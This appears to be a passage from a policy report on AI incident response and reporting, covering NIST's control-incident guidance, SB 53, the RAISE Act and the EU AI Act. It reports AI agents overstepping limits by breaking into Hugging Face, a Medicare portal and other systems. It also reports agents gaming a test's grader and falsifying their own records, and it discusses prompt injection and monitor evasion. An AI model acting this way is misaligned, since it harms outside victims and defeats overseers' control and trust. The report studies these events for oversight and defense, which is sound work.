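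Speakers also discussed whether AI needs a new kind of incident response. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that the usual sequence of stages still works, but each stage has a weak spot when agents are involved. For example, cutting off part of a network may not contain an agent that still has permission to act elsewhere, and investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did unless the team recorded the right details beforehand. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face was on a panel about who is responsible for what, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems.

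The October guidance keeps the usual stages but covers much less than the workshop did. It concerns agents that exceed the limits their operators set, so it offers little help with a sycophantic chatbot or a gun detector's error.

### Control incidents and control near misses

In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to keep them on task or under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

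A control incident need not harm anybody. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further can count as one, whereas the OECD would call this at most a hazard. Developers can therefore study a failure of control before it harms someone.

An incident is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident if its source is an AI system. The Hugging Face intrusion was both, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or operating a machine it was supposed to leave alone.

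Three events show how the definitions work. In the first, an attacker hides an instruction on a webpage, and an agent reads it and sends him the user's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agencies count the action as instructed because an attacker directed it, so they would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, and the event is a cybersecurity incident instead. To repair the system, engineers need to know whether the agent followed an attacker's instruction or broke its limits unprompted. That matters much less in the first hour, when files are leaving the company and nobody knows why, so the team should stop the agent first and classify the event afterwards.

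In the second case, an agent submits a real form during a practice task, as Claude did on the State Department's website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this looks like a control incident. He seems right, because nobody had hacked the model and its operator had meant it to use a practice site. A company might still argue that the event was not "significant", because the applications were incomplete and the department processed none of them. NSA (2026) made that argument easier in its press release, which describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". The guidance itself has no such condition. Its wording is better for prevention, since the agent made the same mistake whether or not an official processed the form.

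In the third, an agent tries to reach the internet and a network filter stops it. No limit failed, so this is not a control incident, but it may be a near miss. The AI Incident Database would usually exclude it because a built-in safeguard worked. The agencies' definition is looser, but a big training run might produce thousands of blocked requests a day, and a team that recorded them all as near misses would struggle to find the important ones. A team could instead record an attempt only if it got past at least one barrier, or if only one barrier was there to stop it.

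### The practices in use

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the practices by stage. The table's last column suggests what government could gain if companies follow them.

| Stage | Practice | Possible gain for government |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Fewer agents reach public systems, including its own |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | An affected agency knows whom to call |
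| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Earlier warnings, since companies can't report what they haven't noticed |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | More reason to believe a company that reports no incidents |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Records to check against the company's account |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Less damage while officials work out what is happening |
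| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Fewer repeats of the same incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Public bodies and businesses can protect themselves sooner |
| Report | 9. Notify government | A view across companies that compete with one another |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Facts that legislators and outside researchers can use |

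Suppose a developer is training an agent to file insurance claims on a practice copy of an insurer's website. Engineers give the agent access only to the practice site and whatever else it needs. They run each attempt on a machine that they delete afterwards. They also tell the agent to stop if the practice site fails to load. But the agencies advise companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" security flaws, so the network has to block the insurer's real site even if the agent ignores its instructions. Before relying on these barriers, the team has people and AI systems try to get through them. It uses AI systems for this only where an escape could not damage anything critical.

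The second practice is to prepare people for incidents. The developer decides in advance what counts as an incident and how serious each kind is, rehearses its response, and sets up a way for outsiders to report problems. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, also advises teams to list every account and key that a system uses and to document how that system fails. He argues that the teams that respond well are the ones that did this work before anything went wrong.

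For detection, the team watches for activity the task doesn't require, such as a request to the insurer's real site. It also has to test the monitor, for instance by making such a request itself and seeing whether the alarm goes off. The agent must not be able to switch off the monitor or change its records.

The agencies warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Johnson. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that because of the volume of data. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 4,500 people a working year. People can still read a sample and everything that looks serious, and a network block doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Experts who spoke to Johnson favoured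 combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring.

After an alert, the team needs to save the evidence and stop the agent, but these goals can conflict. Deleting each machine after use keeps an agent from leaving anything behind for the next agent, but it also deletes evidence. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, told the workshop's organisers that AI infrastructure is often short-lived and unlogged. The team should therefore send tamper-resistant logs to a separate system from the start. The agencies list saving evidence before shutting down the agent, but if the agent is filing real claims and the logs aren't safe yet, the team should still stop it first.

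Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, especially after a company has deployed it to customers. Saul recommends drawing up a decision tree beforehand that covers what the team can isolate without breaking the service and what harm would result from doing nothing. Stopping an agent during training is usually less damaging, because the main loss is time and computing power.

Recovery means repairing the hole that the agent found and testing the barriers again before restarting. In July, OpenAI repaired particular flaws and resumed its hacking tests, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. The agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing about the risks. Involving executives is sensible for restarting, because the decision can expose outsiders to harm and can usually wait a few hours. Involving them in pausing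 could be a mistake unless the engineer on call can also stop the work without waiting for them.

The last three practices involve different readers. The insurer needs to know that night which claims are false, while the government needs to know whether other developers have had the same problem. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit. In his contribution to the workshop, he argued that people often confuse incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, and so risk building systems that do none of them well. The developer in this example should send the insurer a short warning immediately and publish its root-cause analysis later. Hoefer adds that the guidance provides channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about near misses as well as incidents. Those reports could be especially useful, because it is hard to tell from a single event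 how likely it is to happen again.

### Objections and NIST's next steps

The guidance is voluntary, so a company can ignore all ten practices. Its advantage is that officials can revise it much faster than legislators can amend a statute. This matters because the technology is changing quickly, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to alter how companies carry out the practices. The guidance also gives auditors something to check. Its weakness is that careful companies are the most likely to follow it. It also can't guarantee that engineers get first-hand accounts of failures. At the May workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure, partly because engineers now have to learn from second-hand accounts.

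The agencies also left a common severity score for future work, although the second practice is for companies to score incidents and some of the others may apply only to severe ones. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest judging severity by both what the agent did and how much it affected any system. But a company that looked mainly at the effect could give the visa applications its lowest score, while one that looked mainly at the agent's conduct could score them much higher. If each reported only its severe incidents, the second company would look worse because it scored more strictly. Publishing a rough common scale in October and correcting it later would have been better, though a bad scale could have led companies to ignore the events that matter.

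Frank incident reports may also create legal risk. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use them, as with OpenAI's post-mortems on ChatGPT, and that voluntary guidance can't create a legal safe harbour.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves affected people and organisations dangerously exposed. The best reply is that developers are supposed to coordinate with affected parties and open channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a victim can use such a channel only if it knows whose agent is responsible, and Hugging Face didn't know that when it announced the intrusion. The guidance is written for organisations that run agents, so a small business that finds one in its systems would need separate advice on preserving evidence and finding the agent's operator.

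On 2 November NIST published IR 8621, a report on the May workshop. NIST says future work includes updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and improving monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. It also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This work should include outsiders too, since Hugging Face was a victim in July even though it was not a developer, deployer or user in OpenAI's test.

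In May, Raunak and Cihon had described two planned sets of recommendations, one for attacks on AI and one for misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm to national security and public safety. That focus would suit the agencies involved, but it could exclude harms like those in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, where individuals risked being investigated needlessly.

### The White House task force and the Accord

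While the agencies were finishing their guidance, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the day before the ten practices came out, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how companies should report incidents to federal officials.

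Hoefer says the task force is interested in a broader range of incidents than the agencies are, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards. A prompt injection attack could therefore be reportable to the task force without being a control incident. Michael's process will need to make that clear, or companies may use the narrower definition to decide what to report. It will also need to define when "immediately" begins. A company might notice odd behaviour weeks before it understands that an agent has affected someone else, as OpenAI did. Asking for a brief report when the company first notices the behaviour would give officials more false alarms, but also a chance to connect warnings from different companies.

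The administration is also relying on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

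The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could start with the ten practices, for example by testing whether a monitor raises an alarm and whether the person on call can stop a run. Choosing the auditors may be harder. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. But a firm expert in network intrusions may know little about why a model cheats on a test. OpenAI used both kinds of investigator after the Hugging Face intrusion, and an audit of agent testing probably needs both.

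## Laws that require companies to report AI incidents

The ten federal practices are voluntary, but several new laws require companies to report certain AI incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has broken out of a test.

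OpenAI and Google were largely free to choose how to report incidents involving their AI systems. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

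### The laws side by side

The table covers four reporting duties because the EU's AI Act has one for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. The two state columns follow the statute texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
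|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
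| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
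| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force | Waiting for postponed rules |

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. In both states, every company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined.

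### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer must report four kinds of event:

1. Tampering with or theft of weights. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
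2. Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. Loss of control. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

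Deception is the only one of the four types of incident that a developer must report even if no harm has occurred. It is also the hardest to judge, because the developer has to decide whether its model's behaviour made a catastrophe more likely.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority that can deal with the danger. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it has little reason to wait until it fully understands the incident.

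Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could warn officials about a dangerous practice before any incident occurs, although each developer writes its own.

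### New York's shorter deadline

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's law used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline as a sharp departure from California's 15 days.

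When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how many hours it allows. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't put off the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating.

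### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this definition excludes near misses.

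Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, in deciding who gets welfare, and as a safety component of some regulated products. The provider has at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the draft reporting form as extensive and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date because they will not have time to assemble it after an incident.

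Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's code of practice does. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI has, agree to send a first report within two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has also published a reporting template. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

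The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and welfare were due to start that day, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply, because those rules establish which systems are high-risk.

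### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

California officials said the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The incident clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four categories. The agents took credentials, internal data and private code, but nobody was injured. The statute counts theft of weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt, so neither category applies, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents.

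The intrusion also involved conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents had evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far too small to meet the definition. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, and even if the loss were that large, it would be a tenth of the threshold.

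It is much less clear whether the incident counts as deception. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents spent most of their effort fooling the program that graded the test, and that agents had falsified some of their own records. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's test measured hacking. However, a lawyer could dispute whether a grading program is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

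Whether the incident had to be reported depends on whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can break into one company unsupervised might do the same to a hospital or a power company, which suggests that it did. On the other hand, these agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing they did came close to killing 50 people. Both the state's reading and the opposite one are defensible. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

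The result would probably have been the same under New York's law, if it had been in force, because the definition is the same. If the intrusion had counted, OpenAI would have met the 72-hour deadline, since it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July and published the next day. The law might also not have covered the research prototype behind most of the activity if OpenAI had developed and run it entirely outside New York.

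Another provision of SB 53 could apply to an incident below the reporting threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the risk of an internally used model evading oversight, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow the framework. The Hugging Face intrusion could have revealed such a violation even though it was not reportable. But the attorney general can enforce this provision only if the framework contains specific commitments and the attorney general finds out what happened.

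Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply, because a model taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system. Under Article 55, whether the company had to report the incident depends on whether it led to one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

- Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health.
- The agents did not cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it cut off the agents and kept operating.
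- A breach of fundamental rights is possible if the stolen data included personal information, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Nothing published so far establishes this.
- Theft of private code and credentials harms property, but it is uncertain whether the harm was "serious".

Fischer and Presta therefore think the definition arguably did not cover the intrusion. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue instead that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

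A similar event could escape the rule if the agents did less damage, or if the victim's losses were harder to classify as serious harm to property. The Act doesn't cover near misses, such as an intrusion that exposes a dangerous weakness but that the victim stops early.

The other concerns unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it never meant to release. If Sol was on sale in Europe, the duty could apply to it. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that Article 55 did not apply, even though the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same.

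OpenAI notified the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Huxiu reported that by late August it had also sent formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. In this respect the EU's vague rule has worked better than California's precise one, because the report went to an official who had the power to ask for more information and did so.

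However, OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but it can't count on learning of every incident without a report.

### Proposals to change the laws

In August 2026, a month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request has some credibility because a stricter law would cover OpenAI's own incidents. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer it to promises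 that bind only OpenAI.

California's legislators heard testimony on the law in October but had not changed its threshold when a new session opened in December. Bauer-Kahan then introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It can't move forward until January 2027.

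Lowering the death threshold alone would not have made the intrusion reportable as catastrophic harm, since nobody was hurt. It could still have an indirect effect because the deception category refers to catastrophic risk, and it is much easier to show that agents' deception made one death more likely than that it made 50 deaths more likely. Naming the event directly, as the bill's separate disclosure rule is meant to do, would still be better than leaving the company to estimate the chance of a death.

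*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed seven changes to the laws in September. One would require companies to report near misses, and another would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering near misses would matter more in California, where developers already have to state whether an incident involved internal use, and where the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold because nobody was injured. Covering training and evaluation would matter more in the EU, because of the doubt about unreleased models.

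Three other recommendations deal with evidence, and each addresses a problem from July:

- Independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's invitation, and the scope they agreed with the company left out its staff's decisions.
- More reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell who is running one. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in before it knew whose it was.
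- Rules on which data developers must preserve. A small part of the agents' communication was missing when the investigators examined it.

GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. Its seventh recommendation is that developers plan how to fix what failed, that someone check whether they carried out the plans, and that the lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's first repairs in July did not keep the agents off the internet, which supports the case for checking.

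An eighth useful change would be to require developers to warn any organisation that their agents break into. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to tell the state, but neither generally requires it to tell that organisation. For the Australian government or Hugging Face, that warning is the most urgent part of a report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, focuses more on making California's existing law, SB 53, work. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence when legislating too early could entrench bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The report advises California to take care over its first decisions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed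 their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate AI and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Better implementation can't solve that last problem. The law was meant to produce evidence about frontier AI, but on the state's reading, it did not require a report about the most closely studied frontier incident of its first year. Improving how officials handle the reports they receive won't inform them about incidents that companies don't have to report. Carnegie's approach and GovAI's are compatible, and California needs both.

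### Objections and replies

A broader duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. If five developers each reported 1,000 blocked internet requests a day as near misses, the state would receive about 12 times as many reports a day as NASA receives from all of US aviation on a working day. Companies could also hide an embarrassing event among thousands of harmless ones.

This is a good argument for leaving out attempts that the first barrier stopped, but not for leaving out all near misses. Companies have recently disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of a model, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A small team could read that many reports carefully. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification that reaches the right people. For most near misses, those people are engineers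 at other developers, who may need only a short technical warning.

Companies also worry that a candid report will become evidence against them. Criminal charges look unlikely in most cases, because the main US hacking law requires proof that someone accessed a computer intentionally. Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. Civil suits are a more realistic concern. If a company reported that its agents escaped in May, the report would help someone harmed in July argue that the company knew about the danger.

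Existing laws give limited protection to companies that report incidents. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations. But neither state promises that its attorney general won't use a report against the company that filed it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that, under voluntary commitments, developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

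A safe harbour should protect a company's report but not the conduct it describes. The law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest report as evidence, while still letting victims sue over the harm and prove it in other ways. The protection should not cover late or false reports, crimes or recklessness, much as aviation's confidential scheme excludes crimes and accidents. However, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, so a victim who cannot use its report may have little else. That is a reason to start with a pilot, as GovAI suggests. Officials could begin with near misses, because there is usually no victim to compensate and the facts are most likely to stay hidden.

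SB 53 already bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers in other jobs do not get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. In May, an internal team at OpenAI was the first to see agents reaching the internet, and people on such a team may not have risk management in their job description.

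Another objection is that the reports are dangerous. A report describing how agents escaped from several companies' tests would help hackers and foreign governments, and perhaps an AI model trying to escape. California must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and its yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise security. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent other developers from learning much. By the time a yearly summary appears, a developer may have replaced the model several times. It would be better to send the technical details quickly to the companies that can fix the flaw, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about weaknesses in JFrog's software, and publish the general lesson once the flaw is fixed.

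The last objection is that these laws concentrate on a few frontier developers. The legislators who passed SB 53 accepted that smaller or less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this may require another law. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a particular problem because the original developer can't see what a copy does on someone else's computers. If the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident, the developer may never have to report it.

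The state laws mostly don't cover deployers either. The gun detector in Baltimore County, the home-care algorithm in Arkansas and the Epic sepsis model would have fallen far below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Other rules are better suited to systems used in medicine and road transport. Medical device makers already report to the FDA and robotaxi operators to NHTSA, and those agencies know far more about hospitals and roads than an office set up to watch frontier developers. But no equivalent agency collects reports about school security software or welfare algorithms across the United States.

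Article 73 of the AI Act would fill part of this gap in Europe. It covers ordinary systems in sensitive uses regardless of computing power, and the Act requires deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 would also cover a welfare model like Amsterdam's, and discrimination could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. But someone still has to detect the discrimination, which in Amsterdam took a pilot and a statistical comparison. The high-risk rules for welfare systems also do not start until December 2027.

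## Public incident databases and flaw reports by outsiders

Only officials will see most of what companies report under the new laws. Everyone else learns about AI incidents mainly from news stories, which three public databases collect. Their entries range from warehouse robots to fake photographs of actors.

### How the databases record an event

Members of the public and the AI Incident Database's own editors submit news articles and other reports to the database, and an editor decides whether each one fits its definition of an incident. All reports about the same event share an incident number. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (AI Incident Database, 2022) describes a tool that helps editors spot duplicates by finding the existing incident most similar to a new report. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 incidents added in three months (Atherton, *AI Incident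 Roundup*, 2026).

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label given to most of its articles, so it becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe one.

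Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles in leading outlets. Finally, the software compares the new event with the ten most similar entries, and a model decides whether any of them belong together. The OECD does not verify the articles. Its methodology page gives two different figures for the daily number of incidents and hazards, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

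In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Of the first 17 entries, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded only a warning or advice. One was Elon Musk's view that AI could lead to human extinction, which the monitor's software labelled with the harm type "Physical (death)". Such entries don't fit the OECD's own definition of a hazard, because talking about a danger is not an event that could lead to harm. Anyone using the total as evidence of how often AI goes wrong should remove them first.

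The third database, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), also accepts submissions from the public. Its scope is wider, since it includes simple algorithms and events that have not caused harm but might. Each entry has a summary, links to the sources, and labels for the developer, the deployer, the system's purpose, the harm and the response. AIAAIC holds more than 2,000 incidents, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

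Labels are the weakest part of the records. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A search for failures caused by biased training data will find only the entries someone has labelled that way. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to label the reports, and finds that the model agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) found that the model and human raters sometimes disagreed widely about severity, partly because the news reports were sparse.

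### From news story to entry

In Incident 2 of the AI Incident Database, a machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two of the news reports behind the entry. According to the first, an "automated machine" caused the accident, and 54 workers needed treatment in addition to one in critical condition. According to the second, a robot caused it, and 24 of the 54 workers affected were hospitalized.

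An editor has to recognise that both reports describe the same event, file them under one incident number and write a single account. The entry's title attributes the event to a warehouse robot, and its description puts the number of workers in hospital at 24. That is a fair summary, but a researcher who ranks incidents by the number of people hurt would get a different result using the figure of 54. Neither report, as quoted, establishes that the machine used AI. The editors had only newspaper reports, which seldom explain how a machine works.

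### Why counts are not rates

The totals depend heavily on where people look. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. As Atherton warns, this does not mean AI does more harm there. Other small countries may have just as many incidents in languages that no editor has searched. Atherton's roundup for February to April describes similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites.

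Press attention also changes over time. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But the OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if journalists are writing much more about AI. Neither figure measures the risk of using an AI system, because nobody knows how often people use them.

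Incident counts also depend on how a database groups articles into events. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long court case can be counted several times. For example, the monitor's entries for 2 December 2026 include Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025.

Most AI harm never reaches a database, according to Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much two lists have missed. If list 1 has n₁ incidents, list 2 has n₂, and m are on both, the total N is roughly

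N ≈ n₁n₂/m

The reasoning is that list 2 acts as a test of list 1. The share of list 2 that also appears on list 1 is m/n₂. If the lists are independent, list 1 should have caught the same share of all incidents, so n₁/N ≈ m/n₂, which rearranges to the formula. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, the other has 300, and 60 are on both:

N ≈ 200 × 300 ÷ 60 = 1,000

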